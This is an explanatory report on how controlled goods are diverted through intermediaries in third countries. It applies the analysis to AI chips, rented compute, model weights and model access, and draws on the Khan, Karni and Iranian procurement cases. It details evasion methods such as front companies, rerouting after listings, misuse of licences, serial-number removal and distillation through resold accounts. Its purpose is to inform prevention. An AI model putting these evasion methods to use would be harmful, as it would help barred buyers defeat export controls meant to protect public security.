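# Preventing the Diversion of Frontier AI Through Commercial Partners in Third Countries

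## What is diversion, and which rules are meant to stop it?

Diversion is the transfer of a controlled good, or access to it, from a buyer the exporting state has approved to one it has barred. Normally the goods leave the exporting country legally, and a trading company, freight forwarder or customer abroad then passes them on. Buyers working for Pakistan's and Iran's nuclear and military programmes obtained foreign equipment this way. Smugglers now use the same method to move AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, into China. Concern has since widened to include the computing power that data centres rent out and the most capable ("frontier") models themselves.

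In a hypothetical case of diversion, a chip designer in California sells 2,000 AI chips to a server builder in Texas. The builder puts them into 250 eight-chip servers and sells these to a distributor in the Netherlands, which sells them to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller has named a local data-centre company as its customer, but that company is a front. It has an office and a website but no data centre, and it buys for a laboratory in China that is not allowed to have the chips. A freight forwarder collects the servers from a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur and flies them to Shenzhen. Malaysia is the third country because it is neither the exporter's country nor the barred buyer's, and every firm between the designer and the laboratory is an intermediary.

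Real sales channels look much like this, though some are shorter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes some customers who buy directly from the chip designer or server builder, and others who buy through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers scattered around the world.

### What the law covers

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses and polices trade in dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military applications. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). AI servers are clearly dual-use. A server that trains a customer-service chatbot can also improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, according to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS's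 *Part 730* states that many items under the EAR need no licence, or need one for only a few countries. Whether an item needs a licence generally depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it (the end user) and for what (the end use).

BIS's *Part 734* distinguishes three kinds of movement, and the invented sale includes all of them. The shipment from Texas to the Netherlands is an export. The onward shipment to Malaysia and the last flight to Shenzhen are re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another. The reseller's handover of the servers to the front company is a transfer within a country, meaning a change of end user or end use. Because the servers cross no border at that step, there is no customs declaration that could reveal it. An export that will pass through other countries counts as an export to its final destination, so if the Texan builder had arranged the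 sale with the laboratory in mind, it would have been exporting to China, regardless of the destination on the shipping label.

BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. The front company is therefore only the declared end user, and a diverter works largely to keep documents from linking it to the real one.

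BIS restricts some users by name through the Entity List, which covers foreign parties that it reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Anyone who wants to send a listed party the items named in its entry needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. This applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user. The list is weak against front companies, because setting one up under a new name costs little. BIS has tried two remedies. It can list an address without a name, for instance when several listed firms share it. In September 2025 it also issued a rule extending restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties, but in November it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026.

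The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to US-origin items "wherever located". They also apply to foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for the most restricted. For some items, any amount of that content is enough. The foreign-direct-product rules extend the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. These rules are especially important for AI chips because they can cover the resale of a chip that was made in Taiwan and never entered the United States.

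Avellar and Grunewald quote US officials' summary of the principle, "the law follows the goods", and explain that it is much harder to enforce than to state. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but putting the reseller on trial requires an indictment and extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates.

The chip controls date from October 2022, when BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. Performance thresholds determine which chips are covered, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains. In October 2023, BIS revised the controls and extended them to more countries to catch purchases that Chinese buyers routed through third countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. On 13 May 2025, two days before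 enforcement was to begin, BIS announced that it planned to withdraw the rule (A&O Shearman, *AI diffusion rule rescinded*).

### What a seller has to know

In the invented sale, the Malaysian reseller broke the law. Whether the designer, the builder and the distributor also did depends on what they knew. Avellar and Grunewald write that, under the current rules, chip designers and server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them.

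BIS defines knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. It infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A distributor that strongly suspects where the servers are going therefore cannot use the fact that nobody told it as a defence.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* turns the standard into a procedure. The seller looks for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that the goods may go to the wrong user, use or place. If it sees none, it may rely on what the customer has told it without verifying it. If it sees one, it has to inquire and then reassess all the information, including the answers. The sale can proceed if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait.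 If it ships anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation.

Standard examples of red flags include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation, and a customer giving a freight forwarder as the final destination. For AI chips, BIS has added more specific ones: a buyer that received no such chips before October 2022, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

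A firm also cannot escape liability by staying ignorant. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the product will end up. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows may also count as the company's knowledge, so a sales manager's private doubts can expose the firm to liability.

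The standard is a defensible compromise, since few distributors could stay in business if they had to investigate every customer from scratch. But a competent diverter can exploit it. Suppose the front company in Kuala Lumpur supplies a plausible website, a business licence and a signed end-use statement, and nothing in the order looks odd. The Dutch distributor may then lawfully rely on those materials and sell to the reseller. Although the ban on self-blinding prohibits a firm from turning information away, the firm has no duty to seek information out unless there is a red flag or some specific requirement to do so.

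### Three defences

Legal duties do not show where a server is. Ansari observes that the chip controls depend on the ability to verify end use after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do either. Exporters and governments rely mainly on three defences to fill this gap, each at a different point in the chain.

The earliest check is to vet intermediaries and customers before a sale. The seller finds out who the buyer is, who owns it and whether the order makes sense for its business, a practice that banks and exporters both call "know your customer" (KYC). BIS advises chip sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, to obtain a signed end-user certification, and to ask the data centre to attest that it can run the servers. It also recommends site visits, or independent auditors in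 their place. Any firm in the chain can vet the next one, although the Californian designer may never deal with the Malaysian reseller. Vetting takes place at the time of purchase, and Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot provide continuous monitoring afterwards.

When BIS licenses a shipment, it can set conditions that forbid the recipient to resell the goods, or require it to report on them or keep them under certain security measures. These conditions continue after delivery, but they apply only to shipments that have a licence. In the invented sale, the re-export to Malaysia would have needed a licence only from 19 November 2026, when a rule extending the licensing requirement to Malaysia and four other countries took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The conditions can be extensive. When BIS agreed in January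 2026 to consider sales of some older AI chips to China case by case, it required customer screening, independent testing and limits on who could use the chips remotely, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes.

End-use checks are visits to the declared user, where the goods are supposed to be. Officials may make them before BIS grants a licence (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). Officers visiting the front company before licensing would have found an office but no data centre. If they had first visited a month after delivery, they would have found no servers, and the laboratory would already have been using them for weeks. Because these visits take place in another country, and BIS undertakes to respect that country's laws as far as possible, access depends partly on diplomacy.

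Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between verifying the location, the end user and the end use. The distinction is useful because a server with the right serial number, in the right building, can pass a location check while a barred customer uses it over the internet.

### Four things to divert

Diversion can involve more than smuggling hardware. A barred user can try to acquire the chips, rent time on someone else's chips, obtain a finished model's weights (the file of learned numbers that make up the model), or get access to a model that its developer runs. Some of these are easier to track than others.

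| What the barred user obtains | Can it be counted? | Can it be located? | Can it be copied? | Can it be recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Yes, with effort | No | Only by physical recovery |
| Rented computing power | Yes, in chip-hours | The chips, yes; the real user, often not | No, but the user can keep what it computes | Service can stop; finished work stays with the user |
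| Model weights | The file, yes; unauthorised copies, no | Only known copies | Yes, exactly | No, once a copy is out |
| Access to a model | Yes, in accounts and requests | The servers, yes; the real user, often not | The answers, yes; the weights, no | Accounts can close; past answers stay with the user |

Chips are the easiest to control. Ansari gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through computing hardware: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and equipment, suppliers can deny access to advanced chips, and the work the chips do can be measured. Inspectors can read serial numbers, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from trusted servers. But they warn that diverted hardware is not easy to track or reclaim.

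When customers rent computing power, they use the hardware remotely and it stays where it is. Cloud providers already record the type of chip and the hours each customer uses, because they bill for them. According to Ansari, the weakness is that each provider sees only its own share, so a customer can split a large job among several. A provider, like a chip seller, may also be dealing with a front company. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

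Weights are different because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. An inspection that finds the file on the authorised server therefore cannot show whether a second copy exists elsewhere. BIS told cloud companies that help foreign customers train certain advanced models that there was a "substantial risk" of the weights travelling onward "due to their digital nature". Controls on such weights were still in the EAR in August 2026.

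Someone with access to a model sends requests to the developer's servers, directly or through a reseller of accounts, and receives answers without holding the chips or weights. The developer can count the requests and cut off an account, but it may see only the reseller's name when access is resold. Another developer can also collect answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a technique known as distillation. It keeps those answers even if the account is later closed.

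## How did Pakistan's nuclear suppliers get past export controls?

The traders who equipped Pakistan's nuclear programme from the 1970s hid the final user behind intermediaries, as the front company does in the invented chip sale. Some of them later used the same contacts to sell nuclear equipment to other states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was central to both activities. He started with designs and supplier names he had collected while working in the Netherlands.

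### Buying for Pakistan

To enrich uranium for a bomb, a plant feeds it as a gas through large numbers of centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed to separate out the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Khan copied the centrifuge technology of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, after gaining access to it through a subcontractor. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory belonging to the engineering company Stork. *The death of Frits Veerman* (De Klerk, 2021) explains that FDO researched centrifuge metals for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, one of its large clients. Ultra Centrifuge Nederland was the Dutch partner in Urenco, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

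Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who shared a workroom with Khan, discovered that Khan was copying secret documents on a large scale and smuggling them to Pakistan (Van Oudenhoven-van der Zee, 2023). He reported everything he had found to his employer, but was forbidden to speak about it and later dismissed. According to an official Dutch inquiry published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, he told a government working group in September 1976 that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded only in July 2020 that his dismissal was plausibly connected with his reports, according to a minister's letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Export checks could not have caught the drawings, because an employee took them out and nobody declared them as goods.

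Khan returned to Pakistan just as the Dutch authorities were growing suspicious in the autumn of 1975, according to David Albright's *Peddling Peril*. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Pakistan wanted its own quickly. Khan now knew how a centrifuge worked and, more usefully, which European companies made the parts. The Carnegie Endowment regards this knowledge of suppliers as the foundation of his later network.

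Export control lists left Pakistan plenty to buy. In 1974 the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporting states, published a list that covered equipment specially designed for separating uranium isotopes, but the committee did not specify the parts of a gas centrifuge until 1984. While the original list plainly covered a complete centrifuge, suppliers could much more easily describe a valve, a metal tube or a power supply as ordinary industrial equipment.

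Some suppliers knew that their parts might be used for nuclear work. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which relies heavily on statements by one of Khan's later associates, describes a group of mostly European suppliers who had dealt with him since the 1980s. The police believed that some of them realised the parts could be for centrifuges, while others did not because similar components are used in oil drilling and water treatment. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, was one of those who knew. He began working with Khan in the 1970s and supplied key equipment for Pakistan's weapons programme, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. They attended the 2012 trial of Tinner and his two sons, and Albright's institute had earlier assisted the prosecutors.

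### Selling to Libya

Khan offered centrifuge technology to Libya as early as January 1984. Libyan officials declined because they doubted that the country had the people and industry to use it, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency's summary of its inspections there. Meetings between 1989 and 1991 produced a deal for design documents and components. The UN embargo of 1992 interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

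Libya approached the suppliers again in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older model and components for 200 more. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a newer model and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them.

The network could not fill that order by buying a few parts at a time, so it had the parts made. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries. The agency named 13 countries where the network had components made or shipped. A licensing official in any one of them would have seen at most a fraction of the plant's components.

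B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, coordinated much of this from Dubai. His family's company, SMB Group, dealt in computers, and he had met Khan after winning contracts to supply air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. In 2001 he took a business plan to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian oil-services group's new subsidiary, which had a factory with about 30 staff in Shah Alam. He presented the job as legitimate work making components for the oil and gas industry, and the staff understood that the customer was in Dubai.

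Tahir also sent SCOPE a consultant, Friedrich Tinner's son Urs, who chose and installed the machine tools. He recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal, the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE shipped 14 types of component in four consignments to a Dubai company, Aryash Trading. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit. An earlier packing list carried the address of another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but on Urs Tinner's instructions the goods went to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned delivery to Libya, so an auditor would have seen what looked like ordinary exports to traders in Dubai.

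On 4 October 2003, US, British and Italian agents stopped the German-owned freighter *BBC China*, and a search in the Italian port of Taranto revealed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The wooden boxes inside still bore SCOPE's logo. They held 2,208 casings, 10,549 positioners and thousands of other aluminium pieces, but none of the rotating parts that enrich uranium.

Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in the network at upwards of 50. What they knew varied a good deal.

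| Supplier | What it provided | What it knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner (Switzerland) | Components, machine tools and expertise | They admitted knowing by 1998 or 1999 that they were helping a Libyan weapons programme |
| Gotthard Lerch (German, living in Switzerland) | Systems to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it off | He had worked for a vacuum-technology company, so he could recognise the equipment; he received a prison sentence of five and a half years |
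| SCOPE (Malaysia) | Machined aluminium parts | Police accepted that managers thought the parts were for oil and gas; the consultant's secrecy was a reason to ask |
| Bikar Metal (Singapore) | Aluminium tubes and bars | Police saw nothing suspicious in the sale; at least one invoice listed a controlled alloy |
| Two Turkish suppliers | Castings, a dynamo, electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | Tahir accused both; one had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s |

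SCOPE is the hardest to judge. Urs Tinner took back each drawing when the part was finished, telling staff that he was guarding trade secrets, and he erased the drawings stored on the factory's computer. The staff accepted this, which is understandable because confidential drawings are common enough in contract machining. Examining the parts would not have helped them much either. Malaysia's own nuclear experts looked at police photographs of the seized parts and could not say with confidence that they came from a centrifuge. SCOPE would have had to ask who Aryash Trading was buying for, and Malaysian law gave it no reason to. The police concluded that the country's atomic energy act did not cover such components.

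The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, however, and other evidence contradicts their claim that the aluminium was not a controlled material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a June 2002 invoice, addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE, for tubes of a high-strength alloy intended for the older model's rotors. A different Malaysian company near SCOPE machined these tubes, which are on dual-use control lists and usually need a licence. Checking the order against those lists could therefore have raised a question about at least part of the sale.

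### The Karni case

Pakistan's buyers, meanwhile, were still obtaining finished goods by the older method. Asher Karni, an Israeli electronics dealer in Cape Town, supplied Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) reports that Humayun Khan was not related to A. Q. Khan and worked through separate channels, probably for Pakistan's own military procurement. The case is unusually clear because Karni pleaded guilty and investigators had his emails.

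The scheme began with oscilloscopes, which measure fast electrical signals and have a role in testing nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) summarises the charges to which Karni pleaded guilty. Humayun Khan was an authorised distributor for the American manufacturer, Tektronix, and knew that certain models needed a licence for Pakistan. Around 2002 he asked Karni to get them and warned him not to disclose where they were going. In March 2003 Karni bought one from a firm in New York state, had it sent to Cape Town and forwarded it to Pakistan. Two more followed in August. All three got through without either man applying for a licence.

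In June 2003 Khan asked for triggered spark gaps. These are high-speed switches that hospitals use in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, and that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States required a licence to send them to Pakistan but allowed exports to South Africa for medical use without one. Karni's attempt to buy 200 of them went as follows:

1. He asked the French sales representative of the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, for a price. The representative told him that he needed a US export licence and had to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and would have no nuclear use.
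2. On 12 June Karni forwarded this to Khan and declined the order. Khan replied five days later that the need was "genuinely medical" and asked him to find another source. Nine hours later Karni agreed.
3. He placed the order through a broker in Secaucus, New Jersey, so that PerkinElmer was now selling to an American company. His office told the broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, and the broker arranged three shipments of 66 or 67 switches each.
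4. In July an anonymous source in South Africa told US agents what Karni was doing. They approached PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the switches before shipping them.
5. The first 66 reached Cape Town on 6 October. Agents tracked them through the United Arab Emirates to Islamabad, where they arrived on 21 October.
6. On 11 December American and South African officers simultaneously searched the broker's premises and Karni's office. US agents arrested Karni on 1 January 2004, when he landed in Denver for a skiing holiday.

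The French representative's warning was a routine control that worked as intended, but it only sent Karni to a different seller. The Justice Department's account does not credit any licence review, customs inspection or visit to the hospital with exposing the deal. In that account, agents approached PerkinElmer after the tip, rather than the company approaching them. The tip was far more detailed than anything an ordinary check would produce. An agent's affidavit, quoted in the Associated Press' *Israeli Man charged with smuggling nuclear triggers to Pakistan ordered released* (2004), states that the source supplied shipping details and copies of Karni's correspondence. Another agent told PBS's *Underground Market* that the information was "up to the minute, almost daily".

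Yet the cover story was weak. A PerkinElmer spokesman told Mother Jones that customers usually ordered five or six spark gaps at a time. Baragwanath did not buy its first lithotripter until November 2004, more than a year after Karni had named it as the user. A urologist there told PBS that the spark gaps had never arrived and "sure as hell are not wanted here". One telephone call to the hospital would probably have exposed the story as false. Closer supervision was possible. When Iraqi hospitals wanted spark gaps in the 1990s, IAEA inspectors confirmed the use of every one, and Iraq had to return the old one to get a replacement.

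Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, estimated that Karni's deals had about a 50 percent chance of staying hidden without the tipster. That is a guess, but the three oscilloscopes suggest the chance was, if anything, higher.

Karni received 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the investigation. In early 2005, law enforcement officials complained anonymously that the State Department had blocked agents from going to Pakistan to interview Khan, the buyer, for fear of offending an ally. A grand jury indicted Khan that April. He denied everything and told PBS that he was a scapegoat.

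### Copies of the designs

A. Q. Khan's network also sold information. In late 2001 or early 2002, it gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. After Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, the IAEA sealed those papers and they went to Washington for safekeeping, so officials could account for them. But the network had also put much of its material into electronic form, including centrifuge and weapon designs, and the IAEA warned that this made it easier to use and spread.

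In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the Tinners' computers. Albright (2008) reports in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the encrypted files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya. The design sold to Libya was for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The newer designs appeared to come from Pakistan's own arsenal, and the weapons would have fitted on the missiles of Iran or North Korea, two of Khan's other customers. The Tinners were supposedly helping the CIA by then and had handed over centrifuge parts, but had apparently never mentioned these files.

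A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digitised designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who those people were. The IAEA also reported that members of the network had access to substantial sensitive weapons information, and that some individuals held documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium. Urs Tinner had reportedly taken the hard disk from his computer when he left SCOPE in October 2003. Khan might have been able to say who had received what, but the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* noted that Pakistan was still refusing to let the IAEA question him.

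In 2007, under pressure from Washington, the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the Tinner evidence it held, some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. According to Albright and Rietz, this failed because the order was so secret that officials could not search the whole government for copies, and because investigators had already shared material with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA. Copies kept turning up in archives. When the government ordered those destroyed too, the decision met opposition, Swissinfo reported, because the Tinners had yet to stand trial. Enough evidence survived for prosecutors to rebuild their case.

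So a government that knew about the files and could order its own officials to destroy them still failed to destroy every copy it held. Copies held by smugglers abroad would have been far harder to find. In 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners were still suspected of possessing secret centrifuge and weapon designs. The same difficulty arises with copies of model weights.

### What stopped the network

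Intelligence work, rather than a lucky find by customs officers, exposed the *BBC China* shipment. The CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The agency knew when workers loaded the five containers in Malaysia in August 2003, and satellites tracked them to Dubai, where someone relabelled the contents "used machinery" and transferred them to the *BBC China*.

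The CIA's information came from inside the operation, but it is less certain who provided it and when. Urs Tinner said in a Swiss television documentary, reported by Dawn, that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment. Press accounts date his cooperation to 2000 or 2001. His father told the Swiss court that he himself had made the first contact. The family signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003, about two months before the containers left Malaysia. The judges doubted how much the Tinners had contributed, because the family refused to give details. They also thought that money and fear had motivated the Tinners more than any wish to break up the network.

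It also covered only part of the traffic. Newer-model components had been reaching Libya in large quantities since December 2002. Tahir told Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's consignment, also aboard the *BBC China*, went on to Libya untouched, and that he sent another load through Dubai without trouble two weeks after the seizure. He was not a disinterested witness, but his account is consistent with a search aimed at five known containers.

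Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme exposed much of the rest of the supply network. Inspectors could examine Libya's equipment and shipping papers and interview its officials, and this evidence led to South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that investigators there raided a company called Tradefin and found the piping, pumps and valves for linking 1,000 centrifuges.

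Prosecutors acted late and achieved little. Lerch served two years in all. Two of his associates in South Africa received conditional sentences, mostly under house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under an internal security law without charging him, and Pakistan pardoned Khan after he confessed in 2004. In Switzerland, Urs and Marco Tinner received sentences that matched the time they had already spent in custody, and their father got probation. The judges said the penalties were too low, but they accepted the plea bargain because a full trial might have collapsed after so much evidence had been destroyed. Using the Tinners as informants had made them harder to prosecute, since Washington's efforts to protect them and hide their work for the CIA helped weaken the case.

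The verdict probably isn't a strong deterrent. The Tinners had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, according to evidence the judges presented, and most of the other people involved were never prosecuted. Albright and Rietz nevertheless think the verdict sends a strong message of deterrence.

When agents stopped the *BBC China*, almost 28 years had passed since Khan left the Netherlands, nearly 20 since his first offer to Libya, and six since the first complete centrifuges arrived there.

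## How did Iranian buyers obtain controlled goods?

Iran's buyers had to hide more than Pakistan's did. Since 1995 the United States has banned almost all exports to Iran, whether direct or through a third country. Even an ordinary American part needed special permission, so the buyers had to make each order look as if it was bound for another country.

### Gauges for the enrichment plants

Enrichment plants use pressure transducers, a type of electronic gauge, to regulate the gas in their centrifuges. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes transducers that need a US licence for export to China and cannot be exported to Iran at all. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* uses court papers to trace how Iran got them anyway.

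The customer was Eyvaz Technic, an Iranian company that supplied vacuum equipment to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Eyvaz bought through an importer, Seyed Jamili, who bought from Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader. From 2005 Cheng sold Jamili thousands of Chinese-made valves, switches and bellows. In February 2009 Jamili asked for better gauges, and Eyvaz specified the MKS model it wanted.

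Cheng got the gauges with help from employees of MKS's wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai. One employee set up two shell companies to pose as customers. Others put the names of real Chinese companies on purchase orders to head office, which believed them and used the information to apply for export licences. The Commerce Department granted the licences. Once the gauges reached Shanghai, the staff sold them to Cheng. According to the Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*, he removed the serial numbers in the city's free trade zone and sent the gauges to Tehran in small batches so that MKS would not notice. Between April 2009 and January 2011 he ordered more than $1.8 million worth of gauges.

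The subsidiary's sales manager, Qiang Hu, had been abusing licences since 2007 to supply unauthorised customers in China, and later pleaded guilty over deliveries worth more than $6.5 million. He allegedly obtained new licences for front companies, one of which received goods worth $4.5 million. According to Export Law Blog's account of the affidavit in the case, he also shipped goods under existing customers' licences that still had unused quantities.

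The second method is much harder to catch. It needs no new application, so a licensing officer has nothing to review. The company named on the licence is genuine and has done nothing wrong, so a background check would find no problems. The Commerce Department relied on MKS to identify its customers, and MKS relied on its staff in Shanghai. Any exporter that sells through a local office depends on that office in the same way.

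The Justice Department's announcements do not explain how investigators discovered Cheng's trade. Photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad at Natanz provided at least one public clue, because they show MKS gauges attached to the centrifuges. British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, three years after the last of those orders. The Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* reports that an American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for supplying 1,185 gauges, and that MKS was cooperating and was not a target. Jamili never stood trial. The United States dropped the charges against him in a prisoner exchange with Iran, according to the Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016).

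### The Mayrow companies

In the 2000s, a group of trading companies in Dubai bought American electronics for Iran with no known help from inside the suppliers. Four of them (Mayrow General Trading, Majidco Micro Electronics, Micatic General Trading and Atlinx Electronics) shared an address and two managers. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009), in *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks*, reconstructed their orders from a US indictment whose allegations no court had yet tested.

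Dividing the orders among four names made each company less conspicuous. Majidco once told an American supplier that it was now called Micatic. In January 2004 Atlinx ordered 120 programmable chips from a Californian company, and a broker supplied a statement that the chips were going to Heliopolis, in Egypt. An Iranian company had the chips seven weeks later. Other orders were for more ordinary parts. Majidco bought 7,500 microcontrollers, small processors used in many kinds of equipment, through the Amsterdam office of an Arizona company and passed them to Neda Industrial Group in Tehran.

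The trade came to light when military investigators in Iraq found American circuits in the detonators of roadside bombs; the circuits had been sold to a trading company in the United Arab Emirates (Lipton, *Some U.S. Exports Veer Off Course from Dubai to Iran*, 2008). In June 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending Mayrow and seven related parties anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations. BIS added nine more names that September, six of them at a single Dubai address (*Amendment to General Order No. 3*, 2006). In June 2007 it added another sixteen, citing "continuing activity" (Federal Register, 2007).

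Setting these dates against the orders in the indictment shows how the network adapted.

| Action against the network | What the network did next |
|---|---|
| June 2006: BIS lists Mayrow | November 2006: Mayrow orders industrial controllers through a company in Abu Dhabi, then microwave parts through Vast Solution in Malaysia |
| March 2007: the UAE closes Mayrow | March to May 2007: Vast Solution places its own orders with firms in New Jersey and Illinois |
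| June 2007: BIS lists Vast Solution | December 2007 to January 2008: Vast Solution orders through another Malaysian company and a German one |
| September 2008: prosecutors unseal charges against 16 people and companies; BIS adds 75 names | January 2009: a former US intelligence official says the trade is still going on |

Each listing seems to have added a company to the route rather than ended the trade, and it may not have added much delay. On the dates that Albright and colleagues give, Vast Solution's three orders through Germany took between 14 and 29 days from order to receipt, while two orders it had placed itself earlier that year took 20 and 25. The sample is tiny and includes only deals that prosecutors knew about. We also cannot tell from it how many other traders gave up after being listed.

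Closing Mayrow had a clearer effect. Its name disappears from the orders after February 2007. But the closure came two years after the United States reportedly learned of Mayrow's activities, in March 2005, and started pressing the UAE, which resisted. By the time the company closed, its associates had an alternative in Malaysia. Albright and colleagues conclude that the Malaysian network gradually replaced the Dubai one.

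American pressure on Dubai may not fully explain the move, because Iranian buyers were already using Malaysia. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *Middleman Arrested for Allegedly Directing Malaysia-Based Iranian Illicit Procurement Scheme*, describe a different Malaysian front, Evertop Services, that allegedly began buying American electronics in January 2006, five months before BIS first listed Mayrow.

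Buyers changed the false customer when they changed the route. In early 2007 an executive at Toos Electronics in Tehran wanted inclinometers, which measure tilt, from a company in New Jersey. He told Vast Solution to name the electrical engineering department of a Malaysian university as the user, adding that "of course you can use any other company" if that seemed better. That autumn he ordered the same model from the same company through a firm in Britain, with the University of Manchester as the supposed user.

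When the indictment became public, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) announced that the government had "broken up a lethal international ring". Officials who spoke to the Washington Post four months later were less confident. According to the extract in Hot Air's *Epic fail* (2009), the 2006 action against the Dubai companies only briefly disrupted the trade, which then resumed with different shipping routes and company names.

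### Electronics for drones

Drones, like roadside bombs, leave behind parts that can be identified. Russia reportedly still depends on Western manufacturers for up to 40% of the components in the Geran-2, its version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. In October 2025 BIS listed 26 companies and three Hong Kong addresses for helping to supply Iran. Kharon (2025), a firm that analyses sanctions risks, reports that drones Israeli forces recovered after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 contained some of the American components involved.

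Investigators can often identify who made a recovered chip, but usually not who resold it. Many of the components are commonly traded items that a distributor can send to most countries without a licence, so there may be no application or end-user statement to trace. Investigators looking for diverted AI chips have even less evidence, because a server running in a data centre leaves no wreckage to examine.

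The Department of Justice's indictment of Hossein Hatefi Ardakani, an Iranian buyer, describes how he obtained a few controlled parts, though its charges are still allegations. US officials have linked him to Shahed drone production, but the indictment never mentions drones. It quotes his emails with a supplier in China who used the name Gary Lam.

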